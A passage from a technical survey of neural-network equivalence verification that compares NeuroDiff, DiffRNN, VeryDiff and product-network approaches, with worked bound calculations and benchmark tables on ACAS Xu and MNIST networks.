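The same neuron feeds both neurons of the second hidden layer, with weights 2 and 1 in the variant, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Since z is the same number on both paths, it would contribute 2z − z = z to the output if the second-layer ReLUs changed nothing. The bounds don't record that the two values are equal, so they allow z to be 0.2 too high on one path and 0.2 too low on the other, and the error grows to 2·0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

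NeuroDiff reduces this error by defining a new variable, x₃ = z, and carrying it forward as if it were a third input. It substitutes the slanted bounds for x₃ only when it needs numerical values. The two terms then combine to 2x₃ − x₃ = x₃, and the error falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

In the worked example the saving is a bit smaller. With x₃ left open, NeuroDiff can no longer tell the signs of some second-layer bounds, so it has to apply slanted lines there too. Those lines scale the two x₃ terms by different factors. In the upper bound, about 1.19x₃ − 0.73x₃ = 0.46x₃ remains, together with some extra constant error. The bounds on the output difference are:

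| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, slanted lines only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, with x₃ as well | [−1.65, 1.18] |
| Exact range | [−1.07, 0.62] |

NeuroDiff spends most of its running time multiplying weight matrices by the coefficients of its formulas, and each new variable slows this down by making those matrices larger. New variables can also be defined in terms of earlier ones. If a second-layer neuron gets a variable x₄, its definition contains x₃, and expanding such chains of definitions for every subregion would be slow. NeuroDiff therefore replaces the x₃ in that definition with its bounds. That x₃ can then no longer cancel with other terms in later layers, so too many variables can make the result worse.

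As a rule of thumb, NeuroDiff gives variables to the earliest unstable neurons first, because their errors pass through the most layers. It also caps the number of variables in proportion to N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + …, where Nₖ is the number of unstable neurons in layer k.

### NeuroDiff against ReluDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested NeuroDiff on the 49 networks from the ReluDiff paper, again truncating the weights from 32 to 16 bits. They compared it with ReluDiff+, a version of ReluDiff that uses Neurify's better bounds for the individual networks. This makes the comparison fair, because otherwise some of NeuroDiff's improvement would come from Neurify's bounds. Both tools had 12 threads and 30 minutes per query.

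On the ACAS Xu networks, NeuroDiff's advantage over ReluDiff+ is much larger at the stricter tolerance. At ε = 0.05, NeuroDiff proved all 143 queries and ReluDiff+ proved 141. At ε = 0.01, the totals from the tables are 138 for NeuroDiff and 91 for ReluDiff+. (The text reports a gain of 53 queries out of 142, but the tables give 47 out of 143.) Running times on property 4 also diverge. At ε = 0.05, NeuroDiff took 1.7 seconds for 42 networks and ReluDiff+ took 2.8. At ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds and ReluDiff+ took 9,115, a reported speedup of about 2,390 times.

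That last ratio mostly reflects the time limit, which ReluDiff+ hit on five of the 42 networks. Those five account for 9,000 of its 9,115 seconds. The true ratio must be larger, since ReluDiff+ had not finished on those networks. On the 37 networks it finished, ReluDiff+ took about 115 seconds in total, at least 30 times as long as NeuroDiff. NeuroDiff was slightly slower on a few easy queries because of the overhead from its variables. On property 10 at ε = 0.01, for example, it took 1.6 seconds and ReluDiff+ took 1.1.

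On the largest MNIST network, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 grey levels in every pixel, while ReluDiff+ began to have difficulty at 4. In another set of queries, some pixels could take any value. With 15 such pixels, both tools proved all 100 queries, and NeuroDiff was 6.8 times faster. With 21, NeuroDiff still proved all 100, but ReluDiff+ proved only 30. With 27, NeuroDiff proved 83 and ReluDiff+ none. The reported speedup peaks at about 145 for 21 pixels and drops to 3.6 for 27, because by then NeuroDiff was also timing out on some queries and the time limit capped ReluDiff+'s total time.

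An ablation on the same network separates the two techniques. It measures the smallest ε that one forward pass can prove, averaged over the queries, so lower is better:

| Grey levels per pixel | ReluDiff+ | Slanted lines only | Variables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 0.79 |
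| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

Variables alone help when the perturbation is 3 grey levels but do almost nothing at 8, while adding them to the slanted lines nearly halves the bound at every perturbation size. The likely reason is that ReluDiff's rule eliminates a variable at the next unstable neuron, just as it eliminates x₁ and x₂, whereas a slanted line only rescales it. Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, so without slanted lines a variable is usually eliminated before it can cancel.

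The first row's single-pass average of 0.59 for ReluDiff+ is also odd. The original ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 whole-image queries at this perturbation size and a tolerance of 1, and Paulsen and colleagues describe ReluDiff+ as only slightly better. Perhaps their updated code also included the tighter rule for pairs of unstable neurons. In the small worked example, at least, ReluDiff's bound of [−0.4, 0.4] follows that rule.

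All of this evidence comes from 16-bit truncation, which barely changes the weights. *QEBVerif* points out that NeuroDiff, like ReluDiff, cannot handle networks that quantize their activations. VeryDiff, a zonotope-based tool by Teuber and colleagues, later outperformed NeuroDiff.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Both tools rely on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. Sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) bounds σ(x + δ) − σ(x) directly, where x ∈ [x₁, x₂] is the reference neuron's input and δ ∈ [δ₁, δ₂] is the modified neuron's input minus x.

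Because σ is increasing, a larger δ always gives a larger result. The maximum is therefore at δ = δ₂ and the minimum at δ = δ₁, so only x remains to be chosen. For a fixed positive δ, the result as a function of x is a single hump. It peaks at x = −δ/2, where x and x + δ lie on either side of the steepest part of σ, and falls towards zero in both directions. If δ₂ is positive, the maximum is therefore at x = −δ₂/2 when that point is in [x₁, x₂], and otherwise at the end of the interval closer to it. If δ₁ is positive, the minimum is at one of the two ends. A negative δ turns the hump upside down. Across both signs and both bounds there are 12 cases, each with a formula, so DiffRNN doesn't need an optimizer here.

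For example, let x lie in [1, 3] and δ in [0.1, 0.2]. The difference σ(x + δ) − σ(x) peaks outside this range of x, so its maximum here is σ(1.2) − σ(1) ≈ 0.037 and its minimum is σ(3.1) − σ(3) ≈ 0.004. Bounding the two neurons separately and subtracting gives about [−0.20, 0.23].

These are the tightest possible constants for these ranges, but because they are constants, DiffRNN has the weakness that NeuroDiff had removed for ReLU. Slanted bounds exist for smooth functions too. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) added them to VeryDiff, building on a relaxation by Banerjee and colleagues. If the slope of σ stays between s₁ and s₂ over the region, then σ(x + δ) − σ(x) lies between s₁δ and s₂δ, and joining the endpoints gives two lines as before. For slopes between 0 and 1, as with ReLU, these lines are exactly NeuroDiff's.

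Kern and colleagues used difference tracking to bound the error when polynomials replace a network's activation functions, which allows the network to run on encrypted data. For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, they proved an output error of at most 0.0003 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The bound for a similar network with ReLU was 2.93. The GELU bound is smaller mostly because polynomials fit smooth curves much better, so the gap is little evidence of how well difference tracking itself works.

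### Carrying the difference through time

A simple recurrent network has one layer that it applies again at every time step. Its hidden state h(t) is σ(or tanh) of a weighted sum of the new input x(t) and the previous state h(t − 1). Before the activation, the difference at step t is

W′δh(t − 1) + (W′ − W)h(t − 1) + (V′ − V)x(t).

Here W and V are the reference's weights for the state and the input, W′ and V′ are the variant's, and δh(t − 1) is the difference between the two networks' states after the previous step. This is the affine rule with time steps in place of layers, so the same W′ multiplies the previous difference at every step.

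Suppose a layer has one tanh neuron, W′ is 2, and each step adds at most 0.01 of new difference. Near zero, tanh hardly shrinks a difference, so the bound after successive steps is about 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15, and it passes 1 by the seventh step. With sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, the bound would level off at about 0.005. In a wide layer the multiplier is larger, because interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values of all the weights into a neuron. Some of this growth may be real, but much of it can be over-approximation error. DiffRNN keeps each difference as a plain interval, so differences from earlier steps cannot cancel later.

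LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are harder, because they multiply neurons together. An LSTM carries a cell state c(t) = f(t)·c(t − 1) + i(t)·g(t), where f and i are sigmoid "gates" between 0 and 1 and g is a tanh. Its hidden state is a third gate times tanh(c(t)). The difference in the first product has the form

σ(x + dₓ)(y + d_y) − σ(x)y = (σ(x + dₓ) − σ(x))y + σ(x + dₓ)d_y,

where y is the old cell state and d_y its difference. The second term shows how error persists. The variant's forget gate, f, scales the old difference, so a gate close to 1 passes on almost all of it.

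The difference in the whole cell state depends on eight variables. DiffRNN splits it into its two products, with four variables each, and adds their bounds. This loses some precision because the two worst cases may not occur together. Since σ is positive, the difference in a product always increases with d_y, so its extremes are at the ends of d_y's range and only three variables remain. The same reduction applies to the other products.

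DiffRNN searches for the maximum and minimum with a global optimizer, which may miss the true extreme, so it passes each bound to dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities involving nonlinear functions. If dReal can't confirm the bound, DiffRNN loosens it by 0.01 and tries again.

### How far DiffRNN gets

Mohammadinejad and colleagues first repeated the test of comparing a network with itself. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, couldn't prove any bound below 2 on the product network, while DiffRNN proved every positive ε. They then truncated weights to 16 bits, as in the earlier papers, and let either all inputs change by 1% of their range or three inputs take any value. The comparison tools were CROWN for feed-forward networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, with 600 queries in each group:

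| Networks | ε | DiffRNN proved | Comparison tool proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, sigmoid, MNIST | 1 | 600 | 224 |
| Feed-forward, tanh, activity recognition | 2 | 591 | 282 |
| Simple recurrent, MNIST | 1 | 502 | 141 |
| Simple recurrent, activity recognition | 2 | 598 | 478 |
| LSTM, activity recognition | 0.1 | 600 | 0 |

(The totals in the text differ slightly from the sums of these rows.)

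DiffRNN improves the number of properties proved more than the running time. It was up to about 1.4 times faster on the feed-forward networks and about 1.5 to 2 times faster on the simple recurrent ones, but on LSTMs it was sometimes slower than POPQORN. NeuroDiff's large speedups came from needing fewer splits. DiffRNN makes a single pass without splitting and returns "proved" or "unknown", so tighter bounds can't reduce its number of subproblems.

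On MNIST, DiffRNN proved fewer queries for networks that read the image in more steps. When all pixels could change, it proved all 100 queries for a 4-step network, 57 for a 7-step network, and 50 for a 14-step network. These networks also differed in width, from 128 neurons down to 8, so the number of steps isn't the only possible cause. On activity recognition, DiffRNN proved all 100 queries of the same kind for an 11-step network, with a looser tolerance.

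DiffRNN's worst result, which the table leaves out, was on LSTMs trained on MNIST. It proved nothing for networks with 4, 7 or 14 steps. The difference intervals became loose after two steps, so dReal had to search much larger regions. POPQORN ran faster but couldn't prove equivalence even at ε = 20, although the scores typically lie between −10 and 10.

Splitting neurons might help here. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does this for single recurrent networks, choosing neurons at particular time steps and checking their positive and negative cases separately. A differential version would have to split neurons in pairs, which can create extra cases.

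## VeryDiff: difference bounds with zonotopes, tested against general verifiers

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues released in 2024, returns to feed-forward ReLU networks and replaces NeuroDiff's pairs of upper and lower formulas with zonotopes. It carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one each for the reference, the variant and their difference. All three share the noise terms that describe the inputs, so a term in the difference can cancel against a term from either network. The experiments are harder than the earlier ones because they use pruned networks instead of 16-bit truncation and compare VeryDiff with modern general verifiers.

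### Three zonotopes with shared terms

The zonotopes for the two networks both start as the input box, and the difference zonotope starts at zero. Each network's zonotope then follows the usual rules, with exact affine steps and a fresh noise term at every unstable ReLU. (The paper's formula for an unstable ReLU leaves the centre c unscaled where λc is needed, apparently a misprint.)

The difference zonotope can contain noise terms from the inputs, the reference's unstable ReLUs, the variant's unstable ReLUs, and the difference rules. A noise term has the same value wherever it appears. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the input terms are fixed to match any input, the three zonotopes contain the reference's output, the variant's output, and the difference between them, respectively.

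VeryDiff can also run in a naive mode, which skips the difference zonotope and subtracts the other two instead. As in the earlier example with ReLU(2.1x), the shared input terms then cancel but the noise terms from the ReLUs don't. Comparing the two modes shows how much the difference zonotope contributes.

### The affine update

VeryDiff splits the difference much as ReluDiff does. Let a and a′ be the values that leave the previous layer in the reference and the variant, with d = a′ − a. If W and b are the reference's weights and constants, and W′ and b′ the variant's, the difference after the affine step is

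W′a′ + b′ − (Wa + b) = Wd + (W′ − W)a′ + (b′ − b).

VeryDiff uses zonotopes where ReluDiff often has to use numerical ranges. It multiplies the coefficients of d by W and those of a′ by W′ − W, then adds the coefficients of the same noise term. This step is exact except for any error already in d and a′.

### The ReLU table

Now let n and n′ be the values that enter a pair of corresponding ReLUs, with d = n′ − n. Let r and r′ be the zonotopes that the single-network rule produces for the two outputs. VeryDiff uses these rules for the new difference, where e is a fresh noise term:

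| | Variant inactive | Variant active | Variant unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference inactive** | 0 | n′ | r′ |
| **Reference active** | −n | d | d − s′n′ + m′ + m′e |
| **Reference unstable** | −r | d + sn − m + me | κ(d − d₂) + M + Me |

(VeryDiff subtracts the variant from the reference, so the signs in the paper are the other way round.)

In six of the nine cells, VeryDiff adds no approximation beyond that of the single networks. Four of these are exact, as in ReluDiff. The other two pair an inactive neuron with an unstable one, and there VeryDiff reuses the zonotope it has already computed for the unstable neuron's output.

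The other three cells need a new error term. Suppose the reference neuron is active and the variant neuron is unstable, with n′ between l′ < 0 and u′ > 0. Since ReLU(n′) = n′ + max(0, −n′), the new difference is

ReLU(n′) − n = d + max(0, −n′).

The extra piece, max(0, −n′), is zero unless the variant's ReLU is off. Its graph lies between two parallel lines with slope −s′, where s′ = −l′/(u′ − l′), and m′ = s′u′/2 is half the vertical distance between them. That distance is smaller than −l′, so a neuron whose lower bound l′ is just below zero adds little error. The cell with the roles reversed works the same way, with s and m computed from the reference's range.

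When both neurons are unstable, the new difference lies between 0 and d, as it did for ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. Let d range over [d₁, d₂] with d₁ < 0 < d₂. VeryDiff takes NeuroDiff's lower line, which rises from d₁ to 0 and has slope κ = −d₁/(d₂ − d₁). A zonotope needs a parallel upper line, so VeryDiff shifts this one up by 2M, where 2M is the larger of −d₁ and d₂. (If d is never negative, the bounds are the constants 0 and d₂. If it is never positive, they are d and d − d₁.)

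The size of this error term depends only on the range of d. If two neurons each range over [−100, 100] but never differ by more than 0.1, their ReLUs add an error of at most 0.05 in either direction. In the naive comparison, each ReLU would add an error of 25 in either direction.

For two identical networks d is always zero, so M is zero too and the difference zonotope stays at exactly zero through every layer.

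### One doubly unstable neuron in numbers

Take the earlier example again, with ReLU(2.1x) in the reference, ReLU(2x) in the variant and x in [−1, 1]. Subtracting separate zonotopes gave [−1.1, 1.05]. Here d = −0.1x, which ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], so κ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and M = 0.05. The rule gives

0.5(−0.1x − 0.1) + 0.05 + 0.05e₃ = −0.05x + 0.05e₃.

This ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], and the true range is [−0.1, 0]. The tighter version of ReluDiff's rule gives the same interval, but VeryDiff's result still contains x.

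That matters at the next layer. Suppose the neuron's outgoing edge has weight 1 in the reference and 1.05 in the variant. The two weight changes then compensate for each other exactly, because 1.05 · ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2.1x), and the true difference is zero. The variant's zonotope after the ReLU is x + 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so the affine update gives

1 · (−0.05x + 0.05e₃) + 0.05 · (x + 0.5 + 0.5e₂) = 0.025 + 0.025e₂ + 0.05e₃.

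The x terms cancel, and the bound is [−0.05, 0.1]. With the plain intervals [−0.1, 0.1] and [0, 2] in place of the zonotopes, the bound would be twice as wide, at [−0.1, 0.2]. The naive comparison gives [−1.05, 1.05]. The x terms and the constants cancel there too, and all of the width comes from the two ReLUs' separate noise terms.

Parallel lines can widen the interval, though. If d ranges over [−0.3, 0.1], the lower line rises from −0.3 to 0 and the upper line from 0 to 0.3, so the interval becomes [−0.3, 0.3]. ReluDiff's constants would give [−0.3, 0.1]. Using the slope of NeuroDiff's upper line would avoid this widening with an error term of the same size, but the same problem would then occur when d's range extends further above zero than below it. Choosing the slope separately for each neuron looks like an improvement that would take little extra computation.

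### Checking the result and splitting

VeryDiff checks ε-equivalence in much the same loop as ReluDiff, but it checks the difference bound of every output. To look for a real violation, it tries the centre of the input region and the inputs that look worst according to the zonotope.

VeryDiff considers two effects when choosing which input to split. Splitting an input shrinks its own noise term, and it can also make unstable neurons stable or at least narrow their ranges. A zonotope directly records only the first kind of influence, because the noise term from a ReLU does not identify the inputs that caused it. VeryDiff therefore stores, for each such term, how strongly each input affected the neuron that introduced it. In the toy network from the introduction to zonotopes, y = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃, and e₃ came from a neuron whose input was 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. So x₁ scores 0.25 + 0.25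 · 0.5 = 0.375, and x₂ scores 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875. VeryDiff scales these scores by the inputs' ranges and splits the input with the highest result.

The heuristic adds up the scores over both networks' outputs and doesn't use the difference zonotope. This is surprising, since Paulsen and colleagues argued that an input can strongly affect both networks but barely affect their difference. Perhaps removing unstable neurons matters more in practice. Teuber and colleagues say only that the heuristic beat simpler ones in preliminary experiments, and leave a proper study to future work.

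VeryDiff also drops the noise term of any input that can't vary. If only 15 of an image's 784 pixels can vary, it starts with 15 noise terms instead of 784.

### Proving ε-equivalence of pruned networks

The main benchmarks come from VeriPrune, an earlier tool for pruned networks. One set has 306 queries with ε = 0.05 on 45 ACAS Xu networks, from which VeriPrune's developers removed 5 to 30 percent of the neurons. The other has 701 queries with ε = 1 on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, from which they removed 5 percent. In the MNIST queries, either every pixel can change by 3 to 6 grey levels, or 15 to 24 pixels can take any value. Teuber and colleagues left out queries where the centre of the region already violates the property. Every tool ran on one processor thread with a limit of two minutes per query.

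Two of the competing tools specialize in equivalence but don't track differences. NNEquiv is the 2021 method that splits both networks exactly, and MILPEquiv encodes the pair as a mixed-integer linear program. The other two, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, are general verifiers that ran on product networks. At the 2024 verification competition, α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool and Marabou was the fastest that uses only a CPU.

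| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | ACAS Xu: median speedup of VeryDiff | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexamples | MNIST: median speedup of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – | 352 | 62 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 | – | – | – |

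(MILPEquiv timed out so often on MNIST that Teuber and colleagues stopped after 400 queries, with 7 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Marabou also returned 13 false counterexamples, which they reported to its developers as a possible bug.)

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 queries. On MNIST, it proved twice as many queries as α,β-CROWN, the next best tool. Its lead was greatest on the larger input regions, where the other tools almost always ran out of time.

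The speedups are harder to interpret than the counts. Each is a median over the queries that both tools solved, whether by proof or by counterexample. NNEquiv proved nothing on MNIST, so its figure of 12.6 covers only counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues warn that the 516.9 for α,β-CROWN on MNIST may be exaggerated, because the recommended configuration spends 80 percent of its time refining the bounds of individual neurons, but they stand by the difference in the number of solved queries. α,β-CROWN was also restricted to one CPU thread, which puts the tools on equal hardware but presumably isn't how most people would use it.

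On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, fewer than even NNEquiv. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because it runs adversarial attacks early on, which search directly for a violating input. VeryDiff only tries a few points per region. A tool that tracks differences could also run such an attack first, and they list this as future work.

### Against NeuroDiff

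NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison. Its code only checks whether one output, usually the predicted class, changes by more than ε, and its splitting heuristic aims at that one output. Teuber and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the heuristic to all outputs, so they ran VeryDiff on NeuroDiff's easier property instead. This comparison used 338 queries on ACAS Xu and 1,089 on three MNIST networks:

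| Queries | VeryDiff proved | NeuroDiff proved | Median speedup of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The gain on MNIST is modest, at 11.5 percent more proofs. That makes sense if most of the benefit on images comes from difference tracking, which both tools use. The comparison can't isolate the effect of zonotopes, because the tools also differ in how they split inputs and in many other ways.

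### Switching the difference zonotope off

The ablation is more informative about difference tracking because it changes only that part of the program. Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with the difference zonotope and then in its naive mode. They also added a set of MNIST networks from which they had pruned 21 or 51 percent of the weights before training them further. The further training changed the remaining weights as well, but test accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. This set has 3,200 queries on four variants, some much larger than the network in the VeriPrune set.

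| ε-equivalence queries | Proved with difference zonotope | Proved without | Median speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| MNIST, pruned | 352 | 23 | 0.9 | 3,008.3 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 | 5.1 | 3,326.4 |

On MNIST, VeryDiff loses over 90% of its proofs on the pruned network and over 75% on the retrained ones without the difference zonotope. In naive mode, it proves nothing on the larger regions. Images have too many inputs for splitting to make up for a loose bound, so the first few passes must produce tight enough bounds.

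The median speedup of 0.9 on the pruned MNIST network is consistent with this because it covers only queries that both modes solved, leaving out the hundreds that only the difference zonotope could solve. The queries it covers were easy enough for the naive mode, and on them the third zonotope mostly adds computation.

On ACAS Xu, the difference zonotope added one proof to the 149 from naive mode. It could have added at most four, because VeryDiff found counterexamples to 153 of the 306 queries. The difference zonotope also slowed the median query to 0.8 times the naive speed. The networks have only five inputs, so VeryDiff can reach a tight bound in either mode by splitting the input region, and naive mode gets through more subregions in the same time.

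Two differences between the experiments probably explain why ReluDiff achieved large speedups on these same networks. First, ReluDiff was compared with ReluVal, which loses the link to the shared input at every unstable neuron, whereas naive zonotopes keep some of it. Second, truncation to 16 bits leaves the true difference tiny compared with ε, so a tight bound can finish the proof early. Removing up to 30 percent of the neurons, by contrast, creates larger differences that may come close to ε in parts of the region, and a verifier has to examine those parts closely however well it tracks the difference.

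The ablation also helps explain VeryDiff's lead over general verifiers. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff's naive mode proved 149 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so the lead there must come from parts of the design other than difference tracking, such as fast zonotope passes and a good choice of splits. On MNIST, the naive mode proved 23 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 175 and the full version of VeryDiff proved 352, so the difference zonotope does account for the lead there.

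(For Top-1 equivalence, switching the difference zonotope on gave no gain on any benchmark.)

### The case for product networks

Around the same time, Habeeb and Prabhakar argued that special tools might not be necessary. Their abstract in the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *NFM 2024* (2024) programme describes a way to transform the two networks so that checking ε-equivalence becomes an ordinary reachability problem, that is, computing the set of outputs a network can produce. They tested several existing reachability tools on the transformed problem and compared their approach with other ε-equivalence algorithms. They report benefits for their approach and identify which tools suit it.

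A follow-up paper shows how such a construction works. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, merge two networks with two kinds of building block. An identity block passes non-negative values through extra ReLU layers unchanged, so it can lengthen a network without altering its output. A difference block computes

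|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

for each pair of values and adds up the results.

Equivalence checking with an ordinary verifier improves whenever someone improves the verifier. It also doesn't require the two networks to have matching neurons, and the identity blocks allow them to differ in depth, whereas VeryDiff requires equal depth.

Product networks can also check properties other than ε-equivalence. Habeeb and colleagues wanted to compare two controllers that each steer the same physical system in a loop. Even if the controllers are ε-equivalent, their first outputs can differ slightly, which puts the two systems in slightly different states. The controllers then receive different inputs, and ε-equivalence only covers equal inputs. The researchers therefore require that whenever the inputs differ by δ, the outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε, for fixed numbers L and ε. The merged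 network takes two separate inputs and outputs both the input distance and the output distance, and the verifier checks the inequality between them.

For a linear system x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where u is the controller's output, they prove that after k steps the two states differ by at most

‖B‖ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹), where g = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

If ‖A‖ = 0.9, ‖B‖ = 0.1, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, then g = 1.1, and the bound is about 0.08 after 10 steps and about 5.8 after 50. So an ε small enough to be reassuring for a short manoeuvre can be nearly worthless for a long one. The method was tested on networks trained to land a rocket.

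### The reply, and how far it goes

Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that Habeeb and Prabhakar had challenged the view that product networks are inefficient, but reply that their own experiments "conclusively" show that tailored tools still perform better when the two networks have similar weights. They didn't run Habeeb and Prabhakar's method itself, on the grounds that it relies on product networks, which they had already given to α,β-CROWN.

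VeryDiff proves more than the best general verifier of 2024 on both benchmarks, but the experiments also support part of the opposing case. In 2020, ReluVal and DeepPoly proved almost nothing about whole-image queries on the larger MNIST networks. Four years later, α,β-CROWN proved 175 queries on a network that someone had actually pruned, without any record of which neurons correspond. The argument that product networks accumulate too much approximation error was therefore partly based on the limits of older verifiers. Because VeryDiff's lead on ACAS Xu doesn't depend on its difference zonotope, only the MNIST results are good evidence that tracking differences works better than using a product network.

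Teuber and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by building difference tracking into general verifiers such as Marabou, which already computes bounds layer by layer. The combined verifier could use difference bounds where neurons in the two networks correspond, and still use attacks and neuron splitting for everything else.

### General verifiers since 2024

The measurements above are from 2024, and general verifiers have since been through two more competitions, the first of which was *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A newer version of α,β-CROWN might well narrow the gap on MNIST. Testing this would require running it on the same pruned pairs, preferably with a GPU as well as on one thread. Until then, the 2024 counts remain the best direct comparison. Kern and colleagues built on VeryDiff in 2026 for their work on encrypted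 networks, but this is weak evidence of its standing because Kern is also one of its developers.

Researchers still use general verifiers to compare networks that have little in common internally. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the small networks that interpretability researchers train to imitate part of a language model. A transcoder receives the same input as a layer of the model and is trained to reproduce the layer's output, using neurons that are mostly inactive and easier to label. A sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of neurons but is trained to reproduce its own input. The labels are useful only if the imitation is accurate.

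Ladner and Althoff built a difference network from the original layer and its imitation and used a general verifier to bound its output over a set of slightly altered inputs. They found the smallest provable bound by binary search and used adversarial attacks to look for large actual differences. For GPT-2, both the bound and the differences found by the attacks rose in later layers, so over-approximation error alone doesn't explain the increase. Including the verifier's bound in an autoencoder's training objective cut the proven difference by about 90 percent.

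This is equivalence checking on parts of a real language model, with 768 values per token, although the verifier handles only one layer at a time. VeryDiff's method helps little here because a transcoder's hidden neurons have no counterparts in the layer it approximates, so there are no small differences to propagate.

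## Agreement on the chosen class: where tracking the difference does not help

Most experiments so far concern ε-equivalence, although Top-1 equivalence suits classifiers better. VeryDiff can check both. But the difference zonotope, which greatly increased the number of ε-equivalence proofs on MNIST, slightly reduced the number of Top-1 proofs.

### Checking classes with a linear program

To check ε-equivalence, a verifier only needs a difference bound on each output. Top-1 equivalence depends on the order of the scores within each network, so VeryDiff uses a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The variables are the noise terms of the three zonotopes, each between −1 and 1. Let f be the reference's scores, f′ the variant's scores and d the value of the difference zonotope. For a class k and a rival class j, Teuber and colleagues maximize

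f′ⱼ − f′ₖ

subject to two constraints:

- fₖ ≥ fₗ for every other class l.
- f′ − f = d for every output.

The first constraint limits the search to inputs that the reference puts in class k. If the maximum is zero or less, the variant never scores j above k on those inputs. VeryDiff repeats this for every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 programs for the ten digits of MNIST. The nine programs for each k share their constraints, so the solver can start each one from the previous solution. A positive maximum may be a false alarm, in which case VeryDiff splits the region as usual.

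The difference zonotope enters through the second constraint. Naive mode defines d as f′ − f, so the constraint is always true there. In the full version, it rules out combinations of noise terms in which the two networks' outputs differ by more than they really can. Adding a constraint can't raise the maximum, so for a given region the difference zonotope never makes the check less precise. It can only hurt by taking extra time.

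Teuber and colleagues ran both modes on pruned MNIST networks, again with a limit of two minutes per query but without the largest input regions:

| Top-1 queries | Total | Proved with difference zonotope | Proved without | Counterexamples with | Counterexamples without | Median speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 | 0.8 | 17.4 |
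| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

They attribute the losses to the overhead of the third zonotope, which leaves time for fewer splits.

The number of proofs fell by only 1 to 2 percent. Tracking the difference probably brought no gain partly because naive mode was already good at these queries. It proved 895 of the 1,199 Top-1 queries on the pruned networks, but only 23 of 701 ε-equivalence queries on one of the same two networks. The Top-1 regions surround test images, and in most of them both networks probably score the same digit highest by a wide margin throughout, which loose, separate analyses of the two networks are enough to show.

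### Why a small difference bound is not enough

In a classifier with two classes, A and B, the reference's margin m is its score for A minus its score for B, and the variant's margin m′ is defined the same way. When m is positive, the reference chooses A, and Top-1 equivalence requires the variant to choose A too.

Suppose a verifier has proved that m′ − m lies in [−0.3, 0.3]. From m ≥ 0 it only follows that m′ ≥ −0.3, so the variant might still output B. Tightening the bound to [−0.01, 0.01] gives m′ ≥ −0.01, which still allows B. To rule B out, the lower end of the bound would have to be at least zero, which means proving that the variant never moves towards B. For inputs that the reference assigns to B, the verifier would have to prove that the variant never moves towards A. If the region contains inputs of both classes, only the interval [0, 0] meets both requirements, and a pruned network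 will almost never satisfy that.

Consider only the inputs on which the reference favours A by at least 0.6. The original bound gives m′ ≥ 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the variant chooses A on all of them. Teuber and colleagues use a similar threshold of 0.6 in the sketch that explains their result. A difference bound is useful when the condition on the reference is stricter than the condition on the variant, but in Top-1 equivalence both thresholds are zero.

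The reference's zonotope sometimes establishes the missing gap. If it shows that m ≥ 0.6 throughout a subregion, a difference bound of ±0.3 proves that the variant chooses A there. But when the networks are similar, the variant's zonotope is usually about as tight as the reference's and proves the same result without the difference bound. The difference bound is needed only if the variant's zonotope is much looser than the reference's.

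### Does the limit hold for every method?

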